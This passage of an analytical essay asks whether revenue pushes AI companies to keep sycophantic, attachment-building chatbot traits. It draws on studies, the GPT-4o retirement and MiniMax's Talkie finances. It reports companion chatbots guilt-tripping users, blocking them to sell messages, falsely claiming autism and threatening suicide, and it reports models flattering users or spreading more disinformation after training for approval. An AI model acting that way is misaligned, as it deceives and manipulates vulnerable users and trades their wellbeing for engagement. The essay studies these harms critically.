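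### A diary study of 16 users

Interviews with people in long relationships with chatbots offer some evidence on that point. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The participants used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI as well as general chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

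Participants said their companions constantly asked follow-up questions, so conversations never reached a natural end. Several companions also expressed needs of their own. When one man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what had made it worry. Another participant said she swore to her companion every morning that she loved it, but she could never convince it.

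In two cases, the behavior was visibly connected to money. A woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO said her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments and she had to win him back. Winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. A man with autism said his companion claimed to be autistic too, and to have a family that had resented it. He found this comforting and thought the app was well worth $40. The companion's story was false, but he might well value the comfort on reflection, so it isn't obvious he would want the company to remove the trait.

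Other traits drove people away. One woman's companion insulted her, objected to her clothes and threatened suicide when she tried to leave. She ended the relationship and was afraid to start another. Another user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come more from the character's description than from anything the company selected for.

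Chen and Hiniker write that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their interviews can establish how the companions behaved but not why, since the researchers did not talk to developers or examine any company's training. The sample is small, participants chose which chats to share, and some had already posted publicly about their relationships.

### Whether users prefer flattery

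Experiments on sycophancy give a clearer idea of what happens when companies follow users' preferences. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to talk about a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticized them. Compared with people who used the critical version, those whose chatbot took their side were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

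The comparison is somewhat biased toward flattery because the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which most people would dislike whether or not they enjoy praise. A separate experiment with written replies gave similar results, but the non-flattering replies also told people they were in the wrong. The experiment in which people chose between sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots is a fairer test, and only a slight majority picked the sycophantic one.

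Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. This is a serious problem for any measure based on approval, because people who mistake flattery for an honest opinion will reward it. If people could recognize flattery, some would give it a thumbs-down, and the ratings would partly correct the fault.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. Their experiments support the claim about users, but only for intentions stated after one conversation. They did not study developers' decisions or measure users' attachment. The trial of relationship-seeking models came closer to measuring attachment.

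Competition for an audience can increase other faults, though not reliably. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. Simulated readers chose between pairs of posts, and the researchers trained the models on the winning posts and the readers' comments. After training, one model, Qwen, beat its original version in 57.5% of comparisons, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other, Llama, beat its original version in 52.4% of comparisons, and its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

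The results for Qwen support the fourth premise, but those for Llama show that approval and accuracy can improve together. The outcome may depend on the faults a model starts with, as Llama started with more disinformation. El and Zou found that misleading claims in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.3% for Qwen and from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama, so most pitches stayed accurate. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches 56% of the time, which suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable substitute for real ones.

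### Whether warmth brings flattery with it

Warmth matters most to the third premise because it is probably a large part of what attached users value. If warmth brings flattery with it, a company can't easily remove the flattery and keep the warmth.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote several thousand chatbot replies to make them warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the new replies, then gave the original and warm versions the same questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad.

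The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests equally often. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies stayed about as accurate as before or became more accurate, so the warmth caused the errors, not the extra training. A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so a product team could make a chatbot less truthful just by instructing it to be warmer.

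This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of the candid and loving characters in the character-training experiments, and it strengthens the third premise. A company that keeps a model warm for attached users may get some sycophancy without ever selecting for it. But the experiment doesn't prove that warmth and sycophancy are inseparable. The researchers trained only for warmth, whereas a developer could also reward the model for correcting mistakes in a friendly way, as people manage to do, though not always easily. This extra training costs money, and a company that judged its models mainly by return rates would have little reason to do it.

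### Sycophancy without a revenue motive

Sycophancy might be just as common if AI companies had no interest in revenue. Developers have long trained models toward the answers that paid raters prefer, and those raters, like users, enjoy agreement. A researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. On this view, flattery is a flaw in a training method that companies use because it makes models more helpful.

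Several findings support this explanation. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. In cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Anyone can download seven of the 11 models, and their developers earn no subscription revenue from people who run them at home. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The warmth experiments also support the explanation, since they produced sycophancy without using anyone's ratings.

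Anthropic also found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, although it forbids flattery and has tested for it since 2022. A trait can evidently persist in a model even when the developer is trying to remove it. But Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude, so this isn't evidence of what would happen without a revenue motive. The same limitation applies to some developers of downloadable models, because they also run their own chatbots.

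HH's history is harder to explain this way. OpenAI already had a reward signal that kept sycophancy down, and sycophancy increased when it added ratings from users. Williams and colleagues expect users' ratings to be easier to exploit than those of paid reviewers, because a model usually has no information about the reviewer but a good deal about the user. The choice of training method is also partly a business decision. According to Williams and colleagues, companies want user ratings because they are free and help personalize the product, and because optimizing for them suits the companies' commercial interests.

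Ordinary preference training may account for most of the sycophancy in current models, though Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how much comes from that training and how much from the text that models first learn from. The revenue argument is instead about what a company does once the trait is there. It would be strongest if a company had measured a model's sycophancy, found that removing it would drive users away, and left it in. None of these studies documents such a decision.

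OpenAI could test whether the model versions that users return to most often are also the ones that flatter them most. In April 2025 it gave several candidate versions to users and recorded how often those users came back. It has since developed tests for sycophancy, which it could run on the same candidates.

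## The withdrawal, paid return and retirement of GPT-4o

The last premise of the revenue argument is that income from attached users sometimes outweighs the costs of keeping a misaligned trait. GPT-4o is the best-documented case for testing this premise. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days only for paying customers, and retired it six months later.

### How access to GPT-4o changed

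On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Users' existing GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that consumers got no notice period. OpenAI made the change partly to get rid of a confusing menu of models, not only for safety. But shortly before the launch, it had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

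The next day, Sam Altman responded to complaints on Reddit by saying that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 the model was back in the menu for all paid plans, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. People on the free plan, whose default model had been GPT-4o until the previous week, did not get it back.

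OpenAI does not seem to have planned the withdrawal and paid return as a way to sell access, since a company that meant to charge for attachment would hardly have removed the model without warning. Altman wrote that people's attachment to specific models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said users' passion for their chosen model "recalibrated me a bit", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*.

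In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. Turley called this routing a safety measure, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). Paying customers could therefore still select GPT-4o, but they did not always get it in the conversations where they most wanted it.

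To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says that questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream Altman gave in late October. He told viewers that some users loved the model and that it was harming others, but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. In November, OpenAI told software developers that it would shut down one version of GPT-4o, and a spokesperson said there was no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*. OpenAI announced a schedule on January 29, 2026, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

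The model remained available longer through OpenAI's API, which lets developers pay to use a model in their own software. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and current shutdown schedule.

| Date | What users lost | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT (restored for paid plans by August 12) | none |
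| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT for individual subscribers | 15 days |
| February 17, 2026 | the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT | 3 months |
| April 3, 2026 | GPT-4o in custom chatbots built by business and education customers | 9 weeks |
| October 23, 2026 | the original version of May 2024 in the API | 6 months |
| January 14, 2027 (planned) | the versions of August and November 2024 in the API | 3 months |

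*Fim de uma era* ("End of an era"; Batista, 2026) reports that the October shutdown went ahead. The two versions from later in 2024 still work as of early December 2026. On October 14, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut them down, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to keep GPT-4o by using the API to set up a version of it on their own computers. But after February 17 the API offered only versions from 2024, which predate the spring 2025 updates, so someone attached to GPT-4o's manner in ChatGPT would have been talking to an earlier version.

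### What OpenAI and the campaign said

In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It wrote that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, released in November and December 2025. It said it could now retire GPT-4o because the resulting improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

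People briefed on the decision told the Journal that safety was one reason for the retirement, though the notice does not list it. In internal meetings, officials said OpenAI had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer alternatives. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o. Employees credited the model with helping to produce big increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to the same report. OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two answers.

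Three days before the retirement, the #keep4o campaign published its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), which rejected the idea that its members have an "unhealthy attachment" and called this description a harmful stigma. The campaign argued that many neurodivergent people use GPT-4o to organize their thoughts and communicate with others. It demanded that OpenAI restore the model, release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and apologize, and it threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13.

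The campaign relies heavily on a survey by two of its own members. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) collected 645 valid responses from people recruited through the #keep4o hashtag and a subreddit for complaints about ChatGPT. Among current GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 90% had looked for a replacement to help with their condition, and 95% of those who looked had not found an adequate one. They had tried Gemini, Grok, Claude and the GPT-5 models. In a follow-up with 110 people, 75% said their human relationships had improved while they used GPT-4o.

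Because the respondents had tried other chatbots, their answers are better evidence that some users refuse substitutes than predictions about imagined updates are. But most of them still had GPT-4o when they answered in December 2025, so they did not have to settle for anything else. They also knew the survey might help the campaign, and people who had happily switched to GPT-5 were unlikely to see it. Duchesne and Xu state that the sample is self-selected and that they have an interest in the result.

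The campaign's own material also suggests that many members are attached to GPT-4o. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) analyzes 61,846 posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. The most common reason people gave for keeping GPT-4o was a trusted relationship with it (36%), followed by the failure of substitutes (18%). A person can be attached to a chatbot without being worse off. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents.

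Other users came to serious harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would feature in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. The Journal's reporters conclude that its popularity and its potential for harm both seem to come from its tendency to build emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people.

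The campaign also accuses OpenAI of making false promises in October to keep people subscribed over the holidays. Its only evidence that OpenAI had already decided on the retirement is the order of events. Still, OpenAI's 15 days' notice is hard to describe as "plenty", and even a sincere promise of continued access encourages attached users to keep paying.

### What 0.1% of users means

Only subscribers on plans costing at least $20 a month could choose GPT-4o, but OpenAI calculated its 0.1% figure from all users, most of whom pay nothing. The share among paying users is 0.1% times the total number of users, divided by the number who pay. OpenAI didn't specify whether "users" meant daily or weekly users, so the number of people who chose GPT-4o is uncertain.

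Quiroz-Gutierrez bases an estimate on 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put weekly users at 800 million in late 2025. 芝士就是力量 (2026) reports just over 50 million paying users and 900 million weekly users in *ChatGPT付费用户超5000万背后* ("Behind ChatGPT's more than 50 million paying users").

| Users in total | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 50 million payers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million a day | 100,000 | 0.2% |
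| 800 million a week | 800,000 | 1.6% |
| 900 million a week | 900,000 | 1.8% |

The share among payers was therefore 2 to 18 times as high as OpenAI's figure of 0.1%. The low end is probably too low, because it implies that only about one in eight weekly users opens ChatGPT on a given day. The Journal estimated that the 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, and 200,000 would be 0.4% of payers.

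Even the top of the range may be too low. The figure of 50 million paying users comes from an online commentary published in August 2026, and there may have been fewer in January. It may also include people on cheaper plans, who could not choose GPT-4o. Some paying users don't use ChatGPT every day, so the share would be higher among those who used it on a given day. Users also had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat, which probably discouraged people who only mildly preferred it.

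The campaign is right that OpenAI's figure is misleading, but even on the corrected numbers, GPT-4o's daily users were probably less than one subscriber in 50. Not all of them were attached to the model, since some used it for work.

If every one of them had canceled in February, the effect would have been hard to see from outside OpenAI. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracks a panel of US customers through their electronic receipts. Of 40,857 people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% were still paying six months later, which corresponds to churn of about 3.6% a month. A loss of up to 1.8% of subscribers would be a small part of the nearly 20% who left for any reason in those six months. Without figures for an earlier period, it is impossible to tell whether the retirement increased cancellations.

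OpenAI's subscriptions have continued to grow, and by December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) ("ChatGPT's paying subscribers exceed 100 million"), which cites Bloomberg. But Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI had expected much of the growth to come from an $8 plan with advertisements. The total is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o's users on the $20 plan behaved.

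### The Code Orange memo

In October 2025, when only paying users could access GPT-4o, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four employees. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

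Some users found GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusions, colder than GPT-4o, and the head of the product treated its failure to connect with them as an urgent business problem. This is the closest the public record comes to showing a company recognize that a safer personality was making its product less popular. The goal concerned use, not revenue, as did the return rates that had favored the April update.

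The reporting on the memo does not mention a plan to restore flattery. A chatbot can fail to connect with people because it is curt, refuses harmless requests or lectures them, and correcting those faults would help users as well as the company. The memo shows that OpenAI had a motive to change the safer model's personality, but whether that motive led to a misaligned trait depends on what the company changed.

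### Personality controls and the adult version

By late 2025, customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid, quirky or friendly. In its retirement notice, OpenAI also mentions controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These options let OpenAI satisfy people who want a warm chatbot without imposing warmth on everyone or running an old model. A user's settings can also carry over to a new version, which would make retirement less disruptive for anyone attached to a general style.

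The settings won't satisfy people who want one particular model. In the follow-up by Duchesne and Xu, all 80 people who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it did not meet their accessibility needs, and 86% of the 110 respondents rejected OpenAI's claim that user feedback had shaped the newer models. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after its release, so anyone who had accepted it as a successor to GPT-4o lost both models in less than a month.

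In mid-October, Altman also announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had forbidden developers to use its models for adult content since 2021, after employees disagreed about Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology. Altman justified the change by saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, but it announced the feature before getting their answer.

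According to the campaign, Altman had promised the adult version for December, but it did not appear. On January 29, OpenAI wrote only that it was making progress toward a version for people over 18 and had introduced a system in most markets to predict which users were under 18. GPT-4o left ChatGPT before the adult version arrived, so by February subscribers who had stayed expecting both had neither.

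### Whether warmth survived without flattery

If OpenAI could make later models as warm as GPT-4o but less sycophantic, it would have little commercial reason to keep the flattery. Outside tests of GPT-5 in October 2025 showed improvements in safety. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It gave advice suited to the user's condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis hotline. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier study also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises.

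The same tests found remaining faults that affect the people most likely to be attached to a chatbot. GPT-5 could not recognize harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI told the newspaper it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such cases. The MIT researchers found that the model still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

These tests measured how the model handled distress, which overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same. A model could respond well to a suicidal user and still overpraise a business plan. The tests also covered GPT-5 before OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the safety improvement came in a model that many users found cold. That could be because warmth and safety conflict, or because OpenAI paid less attention to warmth.

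OpenAI's claim that it kept GPT-4o's appeal in its later models is therefore plausible but unproven. A fair test would give GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 the same conversations, including some in which the user is sad or mistaken, and score the replies separately for warmth and accuracy. It should also repeat them with the warmth control at its highest setting. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, a written instruction to be warmer alone made some models less truthful, and a control that users can turn up might have a similar effect.

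### Why OpenAI kept the model for six months

The strongest evidence that revenue kept a flawed model available comes from August 2025. OpenAI, which had already publicly acknowledged a fault in GPT-4o, removed the model, but customers' protests led it to reverse the decision in about a day. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some of these customers were canceling their subscriptions. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, although free users had lost it too. In October, Altman acknowledged that the model was harming some people and still promised to keep it for paying adults.

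OpenAI may have limited GPT-4o to paying users for reasons other than revenue. It restricted another old model, GPT-4.5, to its most expensive individual plan because, in Altman's words, "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Limiting GPT-4o to subscribers also meant that far fewer people used it. But a subscription fee is a poor safety measure, because a vulnerable person can pay $20 as easily as anyone else.

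OpenAI's safety routing is the best evidence that the company was not guided by revenue alone. It moved sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o, which angered the customers it had restored the model for. Of 129 former users surveyed by Duchesne and Xu, 97% said the routing had contributed to their decision to leave ChatGPT. The sample is too selective to estimate how many subscribers OpenAI lost this way, but the company evidently accepted some losses for the sake of safety.

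OpenAI's explanation is that users needed time to adjust. This is reasonable, and Platformer had recommended giving people at least several months to phase out a model. But an adjustment period usually has an end date. In August OpenAI tied the model's future to usage, and in October and November it gave users no reason to expect its removal soon. When it set a date, individual subscribers had only 15 days, while businesses could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots for another seven weeks. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to help attached users adjust, it would probably have announced the date in August.

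The retirement, however, suggests that the incentive to keep GPT-4o was weak by 2026. OpenAI went ahead despite the threat of a mass cancellation and petitions with more than 20,000 signatures. In May the campaign proposed a "legacy tier", in which subscribers would pay an extra fee for an unchanged GPT-4o with a daily usage limit. OpenAI had not responded publicly by October, according to 量子位. It would at least have tested the offer if it were willing to do anything to profit from attachment. The most likely explanation is that the fees could not make up for the expense, the legal risk and the harm the model might do.

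But an incentive too weak to keep an old version available can still influence the next one. By January, GPT-4o's daily users were a small share of subscribers, while a slightly more appealing default model could affect hundreds of millions of people. The Code Orange memo was about the default model. GPT-4o's retirement is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept some flattery in a successor in exchange for 5% more daily users.

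The case supports the fifth premise in a limited form. Pressure from customers probably led OpenAI to keep a model with known faults available six months longer than it had intended, and the prospect of losing subscribers was probably part of that pressure. The effect was temporary and applied only to paying users, and OpenAI reduced the danger with routing. It is unclear whether the flattery influenced the decision, because customers wanted the whole model back, including its warmth and usefulness for creative work, and the flattery came with it.

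### Anthropic and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic's users can become attached to old models too. On August 2, 2025, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a "funeral" after Anthropic shut off access to three Claude 3 models. One attendee wondered aloud whether everything about their own life came from listening to Claude 3 Sonnet.

量子位 summarizes a public commitment on retired models that Anthropic made in November 2025. The company will preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly or used extensively inside the company, for at least as long as it exists. Before retiring a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences the model expresses about future models. The #Keep4o Community points out that Anthropic's reasons include *model welfare*, the possibility that AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration.

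Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but let paying users keep talking to it. A few weeks later, Anthropic gave the model a blog; it had responded in its interview that it would like to keep writing down its thoughts. The campaign also credits Anthropic with postponing the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at users' request.

Anthropic's motive for offering paid access to Opus 3 is hard to judge, because access may serve the model's interests and also gives subscribers who love the model a reason to keep paying. The blog is easier to explain by concern for the model or by publicity than by subscription income. A case where the model's interests and the company's income conflict would be better evidence of motive. Examples would be an old model that earns money but has a serious fault, or one that hardly anyone will pay for.

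A company can preserve a model's weights without giving people access to the model. Storing the weights costs little and brings in no subscriptions. It also makes retirement reversible, so a company could withdraw a sycophantic model, continue to study it, and restore it if the company later judged the removal a mistake. Some #Keep4o supporters now ask only that OpenAI preserve GPT-4o's weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked the company to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them.

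Publishing the weights would also end OpenAI's hold over attached users, since anyone with enough computing power could run the model and other companies could offer it. But nobody could then withdraw it to correct a fault. The coalition argues that publication would be safe because OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in 2024. Those ratings don't cover flattery or emotional dependence. The coalition wants the version from March 2025, the month of the sycophantic update called GG.

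## What company accounts say about the money at stake

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o without a visible loss because few of its subscribers still used it. A company that depended on a companion app for its income would risk losing much more by changing a personality its customers loved. Published accounts give a rough measure of this difference because some report the products that attract attached users separately from the rest of the business.

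### Talkie and its owner, MiniMax

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, earns money from a companion app, called Xingye in China and Talkie elsewhere, and from selling access to the language, video and speech models it develops. In the tests by De Freitas and colleagues, Talkie was one of the two apps that most often gave manipulative replies to goodbyes. In the draft prospectus for its January 2026 stock market listing in Hong Kong, MiniMax reports revenue from Talkie (including Xingye) separately from revenue from Hailuo AI, its video generator.

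| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie subscriptions | $0.6m | $4.0m | $6.6m |
| Talkie credits for virtual items | $0.2m | $0.9m | $1.0m |
| Talkie advertising | – | $14.6m | $11.2m |
| Talkie total | $0.8m | $19.5m | $18.8m |
| Talkie's share of MiniMax's revenue | 22% | 64% | 35% |
| Talkie's average monthly users | 2.9m | 14.7m | 20.1m |
| Talkie's paying users | 119,700 | 585,500 | 1,390,400 |
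| Average payment per paying user | $6 | $8 | $5 |
| Hailuo AI total | – | $2.3m | $17.5m |

Most of MiniMax's paying consumers pay for Talkie, its app for chatting with characters, but they pay very little. Across all its consumer products, MiniMax had about 119,700 paying users in 2023, 650,300 in 2024 and 1,771,600 in the first nine months of 2025. Talkie accounted for 78% of the 2025 figure. Yet the 311,100 paying users of Hailuo AI, MiniMax's video-making tool, spent $56 each on average and brought in more than twice as much revenue as Talkie's paying users.

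MiniMax counts anyone who made at least one purchase in the period as a paying user, so someone who bought a few credits counts the same as a long-term subscriber. If a subscription cost $10 a month, Talkie's subscription revenue in 2025 would equal the fees of about 73,000 people subscribing for the whole nine months, or 5% of its paying users. At a lower price the number could be higher, but most of Talkie's paying users don't keep up a subscription for long.

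Talkie earned more from advertising than from users' payments, with ads making up 75% of its revenue in 2024 and 60% in the first nine months of 2025. Its incentives are therefore closer to those of social media than to those of a subscription service. The amounts are small, at about six cents a month per active user.

### How long Talkie's users stay

The operating figures in the prospectus summary cover new, active and paying users but not cancellations, so they allow only a rough estimate of retention. By September 2025, Talkie had accumulated 147.1 million users, counted by device or account, but an average of only 20.1 million were active each month in the first nine months of that year. At most about one in seven people who had ever tried the app therefore used it in a typical month. Talkie gained 51 million new users in those nine months, two and a half times its average monthly audience,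 so it must have been losing users almost as fast as it gained them.

Reports from elsewhere in the industry are similar. In KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, an employee of a leading companion app says heavy marketing once pushed the share of new users who returned the next day to 50%, but it soon fell back to 20% or 30%. According to the data firm QuestMobile, people used the main companion apps on fewer than five days a month on average in the first half of 2024.

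These averages don't rule out strong attachment among a minority. An app could have millions of visitors who leave within a week and a few thousand users who would be heartbroken to lose it. But the averages do count against the idea that companion apps reliably make people attached. KrASIA blames the models' weak long-term memory and inconsistent stories, which would make it hard for users to feel that a character was the same from week to week.

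### What Talkie earns after costs

Revenue overstates how much MiniMax gains from Talkie, because every reply costs money to compute. In 2024, MiniMax's consumer products cost 8% more to provide than they brought in, before any spending on research or promotion. In the first nine months of 2025, they had a gross margin of 4.7%, so MiniMax kept about five cents of each dollar after direct costs. It kept 69 cents of each dollar from sales to businesses and developers. If Talkie had the same margin as the consumer products overall, it earned a gross profit of about $900,000 in those nine months. Its margin may have been better, because the consumer products also include video generation, which takes a lot of computing power.

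MiniMax also spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, nearly four times its revenue from consumer products, and gained about 104 million new consumer users, at a cost of 81 cents each. Talkie earned about 11 cents a month from each active user, so an average new user would have had to stay for more than seven months to cover that cost, even if serving them had cost nothing. This calculation is crude because some users would have found the app without promotion. Still, a company has a strong reason to value whatever makes users stay when new ones are expensive and most leave quickly.

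Companion companies have since tried to reduce this cost. MiniMax spent $36.2 million on promotion in the first nine months of 2025, down from $52.1 million in the same period of 2024, and attributes the drop to a strategy of "organic" growth. The leading app in KrASIA's article cut its marketing budget by nearly 90%. A company that spends less on marketing depends more on its existing users, so a personality that keeps them using the app becomes more valuable.

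### MiniMax in 2026

MiniMax has relied less on consumers for revenue since it went public. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million for the half-year, up from $30.4 million a year earlier. Revenue from consumer products doubled to $42.6 million, but sales to businesses and developers grew eightfold to $73.9 million, so consumer products fell from 70% of revenue to 37%.

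In these results, the company no longer reports Talkie's revenue separately. It gives one figure for all consumer products and credits the growth to "Hailuo AI and our other AI-native products". Wallstreetcn's *When the model begins to grow into a platform* (2026) reports that consumer products brought in $53.1 million of the company's $79.0 million revenue in 2025. If Talkie kept earning at its average rate for the first nine months of 2025, it brought in about $12.5 million in the first half of 2026, or 11% of the company's revenue.

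Much of the new demand comes from programmers. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the company's main text models processed more than six times as much text a day in February 2026 as in December 2025, and that use under its coding subscription grew more than tenfold. MiniMax therefore has less reason than in 2024 to design its main models around what Talkie's users like, although it could still train a separate model for them.

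### Character.AI, Replika and smaller companies

Companies that sell only companionship disclose the least about their finances, although they depend most on attached users. Character.AI and Luka, which owns Replika, are private, so they don't have to publish accounts like MiniMax's.

The published figures for Character.AI are unreliable. KrASIA reports 233 million monthly users and average revenue of $0.72 per user, which would mean $168 million in revenue. The same article puts the company's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at $15 million in early 2024, less than a tenth of that amount. The figures may come from different dates or count different things, but they can't all describe the same year.

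The estimates for other companion apps are more plausible. KrASIA reports that users of one leading app pay only $400,000 to $500,000 a month in total. This fits MiniMax's accounts, which show that Talkie's users together paid an average of $405,000 a month in 2024 and $840,000 a month in the first nine months of 2025.

HiWaifu, one of the five apps audited by Rauh and colleagues, earned more than 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) in 2024 and reportedly made a profit within its first year by keeping its staff and marketing small. Its founder, Tao Jiang, found that characters with realistic human images earn more than those drawn in an anime style. This is a modest example of a company learning from revenue what a companion should be like. A finding about personality would be just as useful to the company, and hard to ignore because it has no other business.

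### The largest AI companies

The largest developers earn so much from other work that attached users can account for only a small share of their revenue. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1 to sell shares to the public. The figure in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) apparently covers the first half of 2026, since Fortune later reported $17 billion for the third quarter alone. MiniMax's total revenue for the same half-year was less than 1% of that $16.3 billion.

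xAI, the developer of Grok and its animated companions, now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which filed for its own share sale in May 2026. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features at the end of March, compared with 89 million three months earlier. This count combines people who flirt with Ani and people who ask Grok to check a fact, so it can't be used to estimate the companions' audience.

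The retirement of GPT-4o offers a better way to estimate the amount at stake for OpenAI. Available user counts suggest that the 0.1% of users who still chose the model each day were between 100,000 and 900,000 people. At $20 each, they would have paid at least $2 million to $18 million a month. Only some of them were attached to the model, and OpenAI would have lost only the fees of those who canceled.

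Even the low end of that range is more than twice what Talkie's users paid each month in 2025. A group of users too small to affect a large developer's results can therefore bring in more money than all the paying users of a well-known companion app. A manager responsible for ChatGPT's subscriptions might care about $2 million a month even if the company's investors would not.

### How much use is emotional

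Studies of conversations also help show how much of a general chatbot's business could depend on attachment. Relationships and personal reflection account for only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* looked more narrowly at conversations with Claude, rating their potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality, and factors that could make this more likely. One factor was attachment, which the study identified from signs such as users treating Claude as a romantic partner or telling it, "I don't know who I am with you."

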